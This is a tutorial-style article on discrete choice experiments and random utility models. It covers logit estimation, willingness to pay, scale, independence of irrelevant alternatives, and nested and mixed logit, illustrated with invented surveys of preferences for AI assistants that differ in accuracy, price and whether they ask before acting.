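# Discrete choice experiments: estimating preference weights from repeated choices

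## What a discrete choice experiment asks and what it yields

A discrete choice experiment is a survey method for measuring how much people care about each feature of a product, service or policy. Respondents compare two or more options, pick the one they prefer, and repeat this with other options, often ten times or more. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature counts. The method developed in transport research and marketing, and economists now use it widely in health, where patients and doctors choose between hypothetical treatments or services.

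Suppose a researcher wants to know what people want from an AI assistant that answers questions and can also act on the user's accounts, for instance by sending an email or paying a bill. She could put this question to them:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 2% | 5% |
| Asks before acting on your accounts | No | Yes |
| Monthly price | £20 | £10 |

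Respondents tick A, B or "neither". The example is invented, but every discrete choice experiment has the same parts. The three rows are the attributes, the features that describe every option in the experiment. Each attribute takes one of a few levels: here 2%, 5% or 10% of answers wrong, yes or no, and £0, £10 or £20. Each column is a profile, a complete description of one assistant. The whole question is a choice task (some papers say "choice set"), and "neither" is the opt-out option. Researchers use the choices to estimate preference weights. A preference weight is the change in utility, the unobserved value a person attaches to a profile, when an attribute moves from one level to another, such as from 10% wrong answers to 5%.

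### Why one choice says little

Suppose a respondent picks B. She accepts three more wrong answers in every hundred in exchange for an assistant that asks first and costs £10 less. She may care about the asking, the £10, or both. Her choice shows only that, for her, the two advantages together outweigh the drawback.

In a second task, both assistants cost £10 and everything else stays the same. This time she picks A. So the gap in accuracy matters more to her than whether the assistant asks first, and the price difference tipped her first choice. A third task, in which both assistants ask first but the more accurate one costs £10 more, would test whether she would pay that much for the gap in accuracy. Each answer narrows the range of weights that fit all her answers so far.

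That reasoning only works if she answers consistently, but people misread rows, get tired, or find two options so close that they could choose either. There are also too many comparisons for one person, since three attributes with three, two and three levels give 18 profiles and 153 possible pairs. Researchers therefore give each respondent a short series of tasks, vary the levels so that the attributes do not rise and fall together, and pool the answers of many people. If the assistants that ask first are cheap as often as they are expensive, and accurate as often as they are inaccurate, price and accuracy cannot explain a general preference for them. When two assistants differ only in whether they ask first, a 55 to 45 split suggests a small difference in value and a 90 to 10 split a large one, at least among people who answer with about the same care.

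Louviere, Street and colleagues noted in 2008 that most researchers thought it would take many choice tasks per person to estimate an individual's weights, so the usual result describes a sample. Pooling people's choices this way can hide differences between them. If half the sample wants an assistant that asks questions and the other half finds the questions a nuisance, the pooled weight could come out near zero, which matches neither group's preference.

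Real experiments tend to be somewhat bigger than the invented one. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review, lists one in which 91 primary care providers in the United States completed 15 tasks about AI for breast cancer screening. The systems varied on six attributes with three levels each, which makes 729 possible profiles. In another, 2,108 members of the German public completed 20 tasks about mental health apps described by four attributes.

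### What comes out

The output is a list of weights. For the AI assistants it might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Change in the profile | Preference weight |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers fall from 10% to 5% | +0.9 |
| Wrong answers fall from 5% to 2% | +0.6 |
| Assistant asks before acting | +0.5 |
| Price rises by £10 a month | −0.4 |

The weights are meaningful only relative to one another. Asking first adds 0.5 and each £10 a month subtracts 0.4, so on average people would pay about £12.50 a month for an assistant that asks. The weights also let the researcher score profiles that no respondent saw. If a free assistant that gives 10% wrong answers and never asks scores zero, then one that gives 5% wrong answers, asks first and costs £20 a month scores 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.6, so the average respondent should prefer it.

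A weight measures a change between two levels of an attribute, so the importance of accuracy depends on how much accuracy changes. In the table, accuracy matters more than asking when wrong answers fall from 10% to 2%, a range over which the weights add up to 1.5. If the researcher had only offered assistants with 4% and 5% wrong answers, asking would very likely have had the larger weight.

Without an opt-out, respondents show which assistant they prefer but not whether they would take either. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, argue that every choice task needs at least one option the respondent could really take, often the status quo or "no purchase". In their counterexample, people who cannot afford a Ferrari, a Hummer or a Rolls-Royce can still rank the three, but the ranking has no bearing on what they will buy. A forced choice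 is realistic when the actual decision has no opt-out, as when a shopper who needs a bag must choose between paper, plastic and one brought from home.

### Why not just ask people what matters to them?

A researcher who instead asked people to rate the importance of accuracy, asking first and price from 1 to 5 would learn little about what they would give up for what. Many would reasonably give all three a 4 or a 5, since nobody wants frequent errors, surprise payments or a high bill, and a high rating doesn't require them to give anything up. They would also have to guess which range of accuracy the researcher has in mind. Louviere and colleagues add that importance ratings do not readily translate into choices or sums that people would pay, which are what the economic theory of demand uses.

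Asking people to rank the three attributes is a better alternative, because they can no longer call everything important. But the order doesn't show how far apart the attributes are, so price could be a close second or a distant one. Ranking whole profiles partly solves this problem, because a ranking contains choices. Somebody who ranks three assistants has in effect chosen the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two, and researchers can analyse the ranking as those two choices.

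The case for choice tasks is weaker when the alternative is ranking than when it is rating. In *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) favour choice tasks because people weigh several attributes together in real decisions. But they also cite a comparison with best–worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst items from a list. The two methods gave preference weights that did not differ significantly, and best–worst scaling was less work for respondents.

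### Hypothetical choices and real ones

Answers to choice tasks like these are stated preferences, meaning that people say what they would choose without facing any consequences. Researchers infer revealed preferences from choices with real consequences, such as the subscriptions people pay for. Real purchases look like the better evidence, and economists have traditionally relied on them.

Sales records cannot show what people would pay for an option that does not exist yet. If every assistant on the market acts without asking, there are no sales of one that asks. Sales data also cannot separate attributes that always come together, however much of it there is. If all the accurate assistants are expensive and all the cheap ones make more mistakes, people who buy the accurate ones may value accuracy highly or may not mind the price. In a survey, the researcher can offer a free assistant that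 gets 2% of its answers wrong and a £20 one that gets 10% wrong. No firm would price them this way, but including such options lets the researcher separate the effect of accuracy from that of price.

Researchers can forecast demand for something new from real choices alone, as an early success of choice modelling showed. In the early 1970s, before the BART rail system opened, the Berkeley economist Daniel McFadden surveyed travellers around San Francisco and modelled how each of them chose between the existing ways to travel. Those choices already involved waiting times, fares and walks to a stop, so the model could be applied to the new train. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that his team predicted BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

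McFadden writes that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, because the models overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. He thinks that well-structured hypothetical choices, which researchers have since learned to use, show more accurately how people perceive an unfamiliar product and so better predict demand for it.

The drawback is that a respondent who ticks the £20 assistant does not pay £20. Louviere and colleagues counter that a survey keeps people's attention on the listed attributes, while real markets are full of distractions and some firms have an interest in making comparison difficult. They note that one could argue for either setting as the standard. The noisy market is presumably the right one for a sales forecast, but public policy could reasonably rely on the choices that well-informed people make when they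 can see clearly what is on offer.

### Where the method came from

The statistical idea is much older than the surveys. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to place things like handwriting samples on a scale of excellence, which can't be measured directly. Judges compared the samples two at a time, and a judge who saw the same pair again did not always give the same verdict. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the samples were. He assumed that the excellence a judge perceives in a sample fluctuates around a typical value. The closer two samples are on the scale, the more often their perceived order reverses, so the share of judgments that favour one sample gives the distance between them.

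In the simplest version of his law, where all samples fluctuate equally, the distance is

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples and x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgments in favour of the first. The unit is the standard deviation of one sample's fluctuations. If 76% of judgments favour the first sample, the two lie about one unit apart, and at 92% about two units.

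Thurstone meant this mainly for one judge who repeats each comparison many times. He thought it could also cover a group in which everyone compares each pair once, provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. Modern surveys that pool their respondents rely on much the same assumption, which fails when half the sample likes an assistant that asks and half does not.

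In economics, Lancaster (1966), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, proposed that people want goods for their characteristics, so that a product amounts to a bundle of characteristics. This lets a researcher describe an assistant by three attributes and treat the weights as the reasons for choosing it. Thurstone's normal curve gives no simple formula when there are more than two options. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, set out a model with a slightly different distribution, which gives a simple formula for any number of options. Researchers usually cite this Berkeley working paper by its publication in 1974.

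McFadden modelled choices that travellers had made in the real world, and Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth applied his model to choices made in surveys. Their paper *Design and Analysis of Simulated Consumer Choice or Allocation Experiments (1983)* combined the econometrics of discrete choice with a technique already used in marketing, in which the researcher constructs profiles by an experimental plan. Wang and colleagues credit Louviere and Woodworth with pioneering the method, but date its first growth to Australia in the late 1970s, some years before the paper.

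The economist Carol Propper brought the method into health economics around 1990. Wang and colleagues counted 1,562 papers on its use in health care up to December 2020, with most of the growth after 2005.

### Conjoint analysis

Discrete choice experiments are also called conjoint analysis, which causes much confusion. In traditional conjoint analysis, which spread through marketing from around 1970, people rank or rate whole profiles, often one at a time. For example, a respondent might give assistant A seven points out of ten and assistant B eight. The analyst then fits a statistical model that splits the scores into a contribution from each level.

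The approach descends from conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory of when a ranking of combinations can be reproduced by giving each part a number and adding or multiplying those numbers. Louviere and colleagues object that this is a theory about numbers, not people. People's rankings generally violate at least one of its axioms, and the theory does not account for error, so it provides no way to judge how many violations are too many.

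Discrete choice experiments start from Thurstone's and McFadden's models, in which the attributes explain part of every choice and the rest is random error. If the error is very large, the model predicts nearly equal market shares for all the options, however strong the underlying preferences. If it is very small, the model predicts that one option takes almost the whole market. Traditional conjoint analysis has no mechanism for producing either result.

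The names "choice experiment" and "conjoint" got mixed because the two kinds of survey look alike. Both describe profiles by attributes and levels, and both use experimental designs from statistics. In the 1980s it became common to call choice experiments "choice-based conjoint", as if they were a type of conjoint analysis. Louviere and colleagues reject this. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, had already argued that nearly all conjoint methods can instead be treated as special cases of random utility theory, because researchers can convert ratings and rankings into implied choices and analyse those with a random component too. They also suggested that the word "conjoint" had outlived its usefulness.

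Louviere helped invent the choice experiment, so he is not neutral, but the distinction seems sound. It means that a study's label is a poor guide to its method. A "choice-based conjoint" study is a discrete choice experiment if people pick between profiles and the analyst fits a model with a random part. Louviere and colleagues report that health economists gave up the conjoint name for such studies in the late 1990s, but some kept using it. The most cited work in Wang and colleagues' count is a 2013 guide to designing discrete choice experiments, which is the report of a "Conjoint Analysis" task force.

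## Theory: how random utility turns choices into weights

The random utility model splits the utility of a profile into two parts:

U = V + e

V is the part that the attributes explain. The other part, e, is everything else that affects the choice, which the researcher doesn't observe and treats as random. V is a weighted sum of the attribute levels. For the AI assistants, with a new and rounder set of invented weights, it could be

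V = −0.2 × (wrong answers in %) + 0.8 × (1 if it asks first, 0 if not) − 0.05 × (monthly price in £)

Of two new assistants, assistant A gets 5% of its answers wrong, asks before acting and costs £20, so V(A) = −1.0 + 0.8 − 1.0 = −1.2. Assistant B gets 2% wrong, doesn't ask and costs £10, so V(B) = −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9. V(B) is higher by 0.3, but some people will still choose A because their random part favours A by more than 0.3.

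The basic version of the model makes four assumptions:

- People choose the profile with the highest U.
- The random parts are independent of one another and have the same spread for every option and every person, as Bierlaire sets out in *Logit with multiple alternatives*.
- Utility is additive, so that each attribute contributes its amount whatever the levels of the others.
- The weights stay the same from the first task to the last, and everyone has the same ones.

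The assumption that people maximise utility rules out some patterns of choice across a population, even though a suitable random part could explain any single choice. Suppose 70% of a population would take assistant 1 over assistant 2, 70% would take 2 over 3, and 70% would take 3 over 1. Anyone who ranks the three consistently agrees with at most two of these preferences, so the percentages cannot add up to more than 200%. Here they add up to 210%, so no mix of utility-maximising people could produce them. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) gives the general form of this test, which he had worked out with Richter, but warns that a complete check becomes intractable with more than a few options.

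Additivity builds on Lancaster's idea that people want goods for their characteristics. In *Stated Choice Methods*, Louviere, Hensher and Swait (2000) describe people as perceiving a characteristic, attaching utility to what they perceive, and then choosing. A survey usually records only the "5%" shown on the screen and the option chosen. The weight of −0.2 therefore reflects both how much people mind errors and how they perceive the error rate. Someone who reads 5% as "hardly ever" can make the same choices as someone who doesn't much mind errors.

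### What the random part stands for

The term e includes several things. Respondents may care about something the survey left out, such as which company they imagine behind each assistant, or their tastes may differ from the average. They may also waver, picking A today and B tomorrow, or misread a row.

Psychologists and economists have tended to interpret the randomness differently. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that year's economics prize, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), Thurstone and the psychologist Duncan Luce regarded choice itself as probabilistic, while McFadden treated each person's choice as fixed and attributed the randomness to what the researcher doesn't know. In Access Magazine, McFadden describes a distribution of tastes with a tipping point that moves as the price of A rises, so that more people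 switch to B. A's share then falls smoothly even if everyone is certain about what they want.

If each person chooses only once, researchers cannot distinguish these accounts from the data. McFadden pointed out that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice produces the same choice probabilities as a population whose members have fixed but different utility functions. He preferred the second account because it fits the classical economics of rational consumers, though he granted that randomness within each person might be sounder psychology.

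The interpretation matters when someone acts on the result. Suppose 43% choose A, and a public body has to pick one assistant for everybody. If those 43% have stable tastes that the survey missed, picking B leaves them worse off. If most of them misread the table, B would have suited them too. If everyone wavers, no fixed group is worse off. Asking the same question twice helps identify stable tastes, which should produce the same answer both times, but it doesn't distinguish wavering from misreading.

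### From random parts to probabilities

To turn V into a probability, the researcher has to assume a distribution for e. The logit model uses the extreme-value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that e falls below some value x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x))

This is a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right and a standard deviation of about 1.28. (McFadden's early papers call it the Weibull distribution, a name that statisticians now use for a different curve.)

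Suppose A's random part has the value t. A then beats B if B's random part is smaller than t + V(A) − V(B), which has probability

exp(−exp(−(t + V(A) − V(B))))

If there are more rivals, independence allows the researcher to multiply together one such factor for each of them. But t could take any value, so the next step is to average over all of them, giving each value its density, exp(−t) × exp(−exp(−t)). The exponents combine, and what remains is

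P(A) = ∫ exp(−t) × exp(−S × exp(−t)) dt, with S = 1 + exp(V(B) − V(A))

where t runs from minus to plus infinity and S gains one more term for every further rival. Substituting u = exp(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−S × u) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(V(A)) gives the logit formula:

P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))]

For the two assistants, S is 1 + exp(0.3) = 2.35, so A gets about 42.6% of the choices and B 57.4%. With two options, the model becomes ordinary logistic regression, as Germán Rodríguez notes, because the difference between two independent extreme-value variables follows a logistic distribution. The two-option formula is also the Bradley–Terry formula, which AI developers use to train reward models on people's comparisons of answers.

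The extreme-value distribution is used partly for convenience, but McFadden reports that it is also the only one that yields this formula if the random parts are independent and share one distribution. Luce had reached the same formula in 1959 without any random parts, by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. That assumption can give wrong predictions when options resemble one another.

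A weight multiplies the odds by a constant factor, but its effect on the share depends on the starting share. Asking first multiplies the odds of choosing an assistant by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, whatever the starting odds. A price cut of £1 raises A's share by about 1.2 percentage points when the share is 42.6%, but by only about 0.2 points when it is 95%, because few people are then close to switching.

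### Estimating the weights from the choices

In a real study the researcher has the choices and needs the weights. For any trial set of weights, the logit formula gives a probability for each choice that respondents actually made. The product of all these probabilities is the likelihood. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with the logarithm:

ln L = sum over all respondents and tasks of ln P(chosen option)

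The estimates are the weights that make this sum as large as possible.

Suppose 100 people each complete one task in which the two assistants differ only in whether they ask first, and 69 pick the one that asks. With a weight of zero, the model gives each choice a probability of one half, and the log likelihood is 100 × ln 0.5 = −69.3. With a weight of 1.6, the model predicts that 83 people will pick the assistant that asks, and the log likelihood is −68.0. The log likelihood is highest, at −61.9, when the weight is ln(69/31) = 0.8, because the model then predicts the observed 69.

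With several attributes there is no such shortcut, but a similar balance holds. At the best weights, the average price of the assistants people chose equals the average price the model predicts, and the same is true of error rates and asking first. A computer finds these weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the fit. McFadden notes that the log likelihood of the logit is strictly concave, meaning it is shaped like a hill with a single top, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak. But if price and accuracy always rise together in the survey, the hill becomes a ridge along which many combinations of weights fit equally well. And if all 100 people pick the assistant that asks, the weight on asking has no finite best value, because a larger one always fits slightly better.

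McFadden also proposed a measure of fit, one minus the ratio of the model's log likelihood to that of a model without attributes. In the example it is 1 − 61.9/69.3, or about 0.11. The model reproduces the observed share exactly, but this value is low by the standards of a regression R² because people's choices were split fairly evenly.

*Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016), a task force report for health researchers, describes this model as one of the most common ways to analyse choice data. The report calls it conditional logit.

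The sum in the formula treats every answer as separate evidence, even when ten of them come from the same person. Someone with an unusually strong dislike of being asked will show it in task after task, so their tenth answer adds less information than their first. If the 100 people answer ten such tasks each, and each person gives the same answer every time, a naive calculation uses 1,000 observations and gives a standard error of 0.07 for the weight of 0.8. Only 100 observations are independent, so the correct standard error is 0.22, about three times as large.

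The usual fix is to cluster the standard errors by respondent, which means summing each person's contributions before estimating how much they vary between people. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling*, for example, fits a conditional logit with standard errors adjusted this way. Clustering corrects the stated uncertainty but doesn't change the weights.

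### Coding the levels

Only differences in utility affect choices. If the researcher adds 5 to the V of both assistants, every probability stays the same. A respondent's age or income therefore can't enter the model on its own, because it would add the same amount to both options and cancel out. It can only enter in combination with an attribute, for instance as a separate weight on price for people with low incomes.

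The labels "A" and "B" should have no weight of their own either. NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* makes this point about a survey with unnamed brands, where Brand 1 has that name only because it comes first in the list. If researchers estimate a constant for the left-hand column anyway and it is well above zero, many respondents probably ticked the left-hand box without much thought.

The weight of −0.2 per percentage point assumes that each additional point of errors does equal harm. To avoid assuming this, researchers can give each level its own weight. Since only differences count, they have to fix one value per attribute. In dummy coding, they set one level, the reference, to zero. In effects coding, they make the weights of the attribute sum to zero, so that each weight is a distance from the attribute's average. For the error rates in the example, the two look like this:

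| Share of wrong answers | Dummy coding | Effects coding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (reference) | −0.87 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.73 |

Both columns have the same gaps between levels, 1.0 and 0.6, and give the same predictions. Only the meaning of zero differs, which makes significance tests easy to misread. With effects coding, the 5% level has a weight of 0.13, which might well not differ significantly from zero. That would mean only that the weight for 5% is close to the average weight of the three levels, and going from 10% to 5% would still add 1.0 to utility.

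The coding also changes the meaning of the constant for "neither". Under dummy coding, it measures the appeal of taking no assistant relative to one with the reference level of every attribute, while under effects coding the baseline is an assistant of average appeal on each attribute. Both are valid, but a reader who confuses them could badly misjudge how many people want an assistant at all.

Estimating separate weights reduces precision, so many researchers mix the two approaches. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, a systematic review of 18 choice experiments, found that 11 treated some attributes as categories and others as continuous numbers, and six treated all of them as categories. In *Preferences of women with epithelial ovarian cancer for aspects of genetic testing*, the researchers found that straight lines were adequate for every numerical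 attribute except the waiting time for results.

Additivity can also fail. A user might care more about being asked first if the assistant often makes mistakes. Researchers handle this with an interaction, a weight on the product of two attributes. If asking first were worth 0.4 plus 0.08 for every percentage point of errors, it would be worth 0.56 at 2% errors, 0.8 at 5% and 1.2 at 10%. A model without the interaction would give a single value in between, too high for the assistants with the fewest errors and too low for those with the most.

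### Money, scale and relative importance

Willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight of one pound, with the sign reversed. With the new weights, it is 0.8/0.05 = £16 a month for asking first and 0.2/0.05 = £4 a month for one percentage point fewer errors. A is 0.3 behind B, which is equivalent to 0.3/0.05 = £6 a month, so the two would be level if A cost £14 instead of £20.

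Weights can also be compared in units other than money. *Genomic testing to determine drug response* describes the ratio of any two weights as a marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one attribute that people would give up for a unit of another. By this measure, asking first is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 percentage points of errors. The uncertainty in both weights carries over to their ratio, and when the weight of price is close to zero, a small error in it can produce almost any estimate of willingness to pay.

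Another advantage of ratios is that they don't depend on the spread of the random part. Logit probabilities depend on V multiplied by a factor called the scale, which is larger when the random part has a smaller spread. Researchers can estimate only the product of scale and weights, as Bierlaire explains in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, so they usually set the scale to 1. Each estimated weight then includes the same unknown scale factor, which cancels when one weight is divided by another.

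A second group of people might have the same preferences as the first but half the spread in their random parts, perhaps because they read the questions more carefully. Every estimated weight would then double, to −0.4 per percentage point of errors, +1.6 for asking first and −0.1 per pound. The gap between A and B would become 0.6, and A's share would drop from 42.6% to about 35.4%. Willingness to pay for asking first would still be 1.6/0.1 = £16.

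This is why researchers should not compare raw weights from two studies. If asking first has a weight of 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, people in the second country may care half as much about it, or they may care equally and answer more erratically. The price weight helps to distinguish these explanations. If it also halves, from −0.05 to −0.025, willingness to pay is £16 in both countries and the simplest explanation is a difference in scale. If it stays at −0.05, willingness to pay falls to £8 in the second country and the two populations make different trade-offs. The same caution applies when researchers fit separate models to groups within one study, such as men and women or patients and doctors.

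The scale cancels out when one weight is divided by another, but it still affects forecasts. Bierlaire stresses that the scale exists even though the data can't identify it, and that this matters when applying the model in a specific context. If real customers choose more or less erratically than survey respondents, the £16 estimate for the value of asking first can be correct while the predicted market share for A is wrong.

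Many studies instead report the relative importance of each attribute, which is the gap between the attribute's best and worst levels divided by the sum of these gaps over all attributes. In the example, the gap is 1.6 for accuracy (errors from 2% to 10%), 0.8 for asking first and 1.0 for price (£0 to £20), so the shares are 47%, 24% and 29%. Eight of the 18 studies in the lung cancer review used relative importance, more than used any other common measure.

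Dividing by the sum removes the scale, but the shares still depend on the range of levels. With error rates of only 4% and 5%, the same weights would give shares of 10% for accuracy, 40% for asking first and 50% for price. Rescaled weights also depend on the range. The ovarian cancer study put its weights on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 was the worst level of the most important attribute and 10 its best. That attribute was the most important because it had the largest difference in weight between the levels shown, so wider or narrower levels could have made another attribute the most important. Willingness to pay for one percentage point fewer errors depends less on that range, at least if the effect is close to linear.

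### What happens when two options are alike

Suppose another company now sells an exact copy of B. People who preferred A to B have no reason to change their minds, and those who preferred B can take either version. A should therefore keep its 42.6%, and the two versions of B should get about 28.7% each. The logit instead gives A about 27.0% and each version of B 36.5%.

This follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property Luce started from. In the logit formula, the odds between A and B depend only on V(A) and V(B). Adding the copy changes neither, so the odds stay at 0.74 to 1 and A loses customers in the same proportion as the original B. The underlying fault is that the model draws a separate random part for the copy, although whatever people like or dislike about B applies equally to the copy.

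The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the economist Gerard Debreu with first pointing this out, in 1960. Transport researchers usually illustrate it with buses. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, a car and a bus take equally long and each gets half the travellers. If the model counts red and blue buses as separate options, the car's predicted share falls to a third, although the colour of the buses gives drivers no reason to switch. McFadden uses a pony and a bicycle, and then adds a second bicycle of a different colour. He concludes that not just the logit but any model will make the same error if its predictions depend only on the options' average utilities and not on how similar the options are. Replacing the extreme-value curve with a normal one doesn't help if the random parts stay independent.

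A survey may not reveal the problem. When each task has only two options, no third option can alter the odds between them, so a two-option logit can never violate the property, as Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* notes. The problem arises when the researcher uses the weights to predict shares in a market with five assistants, some of them much alike. It can also arise within the survey if each task includes a "neither" option, because the two assistants share something that "neither" lacks. For example, a respondent who distrusts all AI assistants will avoid both.

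When the property holds, researchers can estimate the weights from a subset of the options and predict the share of a new option without asking anyone about it. Hausman and McFadden devised a test of the property in 1984, in which researchers estimate the model with all the options and again with some left out. If the weights change systematically, the property fails.

One remedy is the nested logit, which puts similar options into groups, or nests, and lets the options in a nest share some of their randomness. The choice then works as if people first picked a nest and then an option within it. The value of the nest that contains B and its copy is

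V(nest) = λ × ln[exp(V(B)/λ) + exp(V(copy)/λ)]

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more randomness the options share. For two identical options this comes to V(B) + λ × ln 2, so the copy adds at most a bonus of ln 2. The shares in the example are:

| λ | Assistant A | B and its copy, each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing shared, ordinary logit) | 27.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.5 | 34.4% | 32.8% |
| close to 0 (almost everything shared) | 42.6% | 28.7% |

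Researchers can estimate λ from the choices along with the weights, provided the tasks had enough options. But they have to choose the nests themselves, which is awkward when options resemble one another in several ways. For example, they could group assistants by manufacturer, by price or by whether they ask before acting. Within each nest, independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds.

The probit model replaces the extreme-value distribution with a normal one and allows the random parts of any two options to be correlated without grouping the options into nests. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed it as an alternative to the logit, whose independence property they called "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". If B and its copy have perfectly correlated random parts, they act as one option and A keeps its share.

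This flexibility makes the probit harder to compute. With more than two options, it has no simple formula, and each probability requires an integral whose dimension grows with the number of options. In 1976 McFadden considered the standard calculation demanding for four or five options and impractical beyond that. Researchers later avoided it by simulation, in which a computer draws the random parts of utility many times and counts how often each option has the highest utility.

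McFadden's pony example also shows where much of the correlation comes from. Some people like animals and others like machines. Those who clearly prefer the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other, so most people who choose a second bicycle would otherwise have chosen the first. A model in which the weights differ between people reproduces this pattern without nests. The mixed logit is such a model, and it keeps the simple logit formula for each set of weights.

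## Theory: weights when people differ from one another

A pooled weight near zero can hide two groups with opposite tastes. Suppose half of all users are cautious, with a weight of +1.5 on an AI assistant that asks before it acts, and the other half are impatient, with a weight of −1.5. Everyone has a weight of −0.05 per pound of monthly price. Researchers offer pairs of equally accurate assistants in which only one asks first.

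At equal prices, 82% of the cautious users and 18% of the impatient ones choose the assistant that asks, which is half of all users. If it costs £10 more, the shares fall to 73% and 12%, an average of 42.5%. If it costs £10 less, the average is 57.5%. A single logit model with a weight of zero for asking and −0.03 per pound for price fits all three averages.

The cautious users would pay £30 a month to be asked, and the impatient ones would pay £30 a month to avoid it, but that model estimates that people would pay nothing. Its price weight is wrong too, because it treats the disagreement about asking as extra randomness, which shrinks the scale. A company that relied on these weights might drop the feature, when it could have sold a different version to each half.

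### What repeated choices add

If each person chooses only once, at equal prices, the two groups produce the same 50–50 split as a population that doesn't care about asking. A second choice by each person helps distinguish the two cases. If nobody cares, half the respondents will pick the same kind of assistant twice. With cautious and impatient users, 70% will, because 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.70.

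Ten choices per person make the difference between the two populations obvious. In the indifferent population, 89% of people would choose the asking assistant three to seven times. In the divided one, only 27% would, and the rest would nearly always pick it or nearly always avoid it. Real surveys also vary price and accuracy from task to task, but the reasoning is the same. Someone who repeatedly accepts higher prices and more errors to be asked probably has a large weight on asking.

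This assumes that a person's weights don't change during the survey. Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018) simulated choices by people whose weights changed from one choice to the next. Models that ignored these changes gave biased estimates and fitted the data less well. They also fitted less well on real travel choices taken from GPS traces.

### Mixed logit

The mixed logit model lets the weights vary across people according to a distribution, which the researcher estimates. For a person with known weights β, the probability of a whole series of choices is the product of the logit probabilities of the individual choices. Since the researcher doesn't know β, she averages this product over all the weights that people might have:

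P(choices) = ∫ [L₁(β) × L₂(β) × … × L_T(β)] f(β | θ) dβ

Here L₁(β) is the logit probability of the choice made in the first task, T is the number of tasks, and f is the distribution of weights. Its parameters θ are usually a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and sometimes the correlations between weights.

The result depends on whether probabilities are multiplied across tasks before or after they are averaged over people. In the divided population, the probability that a random person twice in a row picks the assistant that asks is the average of 0.82² and 0.18², which is 0.35. Averaging first would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as if people drew new tastes before every task.

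The integral generally has no simple formula, so a computer approximates it by simulation. Suppose the trial distribution for the weight on asking is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a respondent picked the assistant that asks in two tasks with equal prices. The computer might draw the weights −1.2, 0.3 and 2.1. The probabilities of picking it twice are 0.05, 0.33 and 0.79, which average 0.39. In practice the computer uses hundreds or thousands of draws for each respondent, adds up the logarithms of the respondents' averages, and adjusts the mean and standard deviation to make the sum as large as possible. Because the draws are random, two programs can give slightly different estimates from the same data.

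If a weight has a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 1.5 would indicate that people disagree strongly about the attribute, whereas one close to zero would indicate that hardly anyone cares about it.

The mixed logit also reduces the problem with similar options. If a company adds a copy of the assistant that asks, the share of the assistant that doesn't ask should stay at 50%. With the two groups above, a mixed logit predicts 40%, which is closer to 50% than the ordinary logit's 33%.

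Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, cite a proof by McFadden and Train that a mixed logit can approximate any choice model as closely as one likes. But this requires the right distribution of weights, and the researcher has to choose that distribution.

### Which distribution, and what it does to willingness to pay

The normal distribution is a common choice, but it always gives some people a weight with the opposite sign. This is reasonable for asking first but usually not for price. If the price weight has a mean of −0.05 per pound and a standard deviation of 0.03, about 5% of people would prefer to pay more.

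Price weights close to zero cause more trouble, because willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price weight. Someone with a weight of 0.8 on asking would pay £16 if her price weight were −0.05, £160 if it were −0.005, and £1,600 if it were −0.0005. At +0.0005, her willingness to pay would be minus £1,600. Hess and Train point out that mean willingness to pay is undefined for every attribute if the distribution of the price weight overlaps zero. The software will still print an average, but it depends mostly on the few draws closest to zero, so a new set of draws can change it greatly.

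A lognormal distribution for the size of the price weight keeps the weight negative for everyone, so mean willingness to pay exists. The mean can still be sensitive to how much the price weight varies between people. If the median price weight is −0.05 and everyone has a weight of 0.8 on asking, median willingness to pay is £16. The mean is £26 if the logarithm of the price weight's size has a standard deviation of 1, and £49 if the standard deviation is 1.5.

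Some researchers give everyone the same price weight, which keeps willingness to pay stable but pushes any real differences in price sensitivity into the other weights. Another option is to estimate willingness to pay directly, by rewriting utility as

V = λ × (w × (1 if it asks first, 0 if not) − price)

where λ is the size of the price weight and w is the amount a person would pay for asking. The researcher then chooses a distribution for w itself and never has to divide by a weight near zero.

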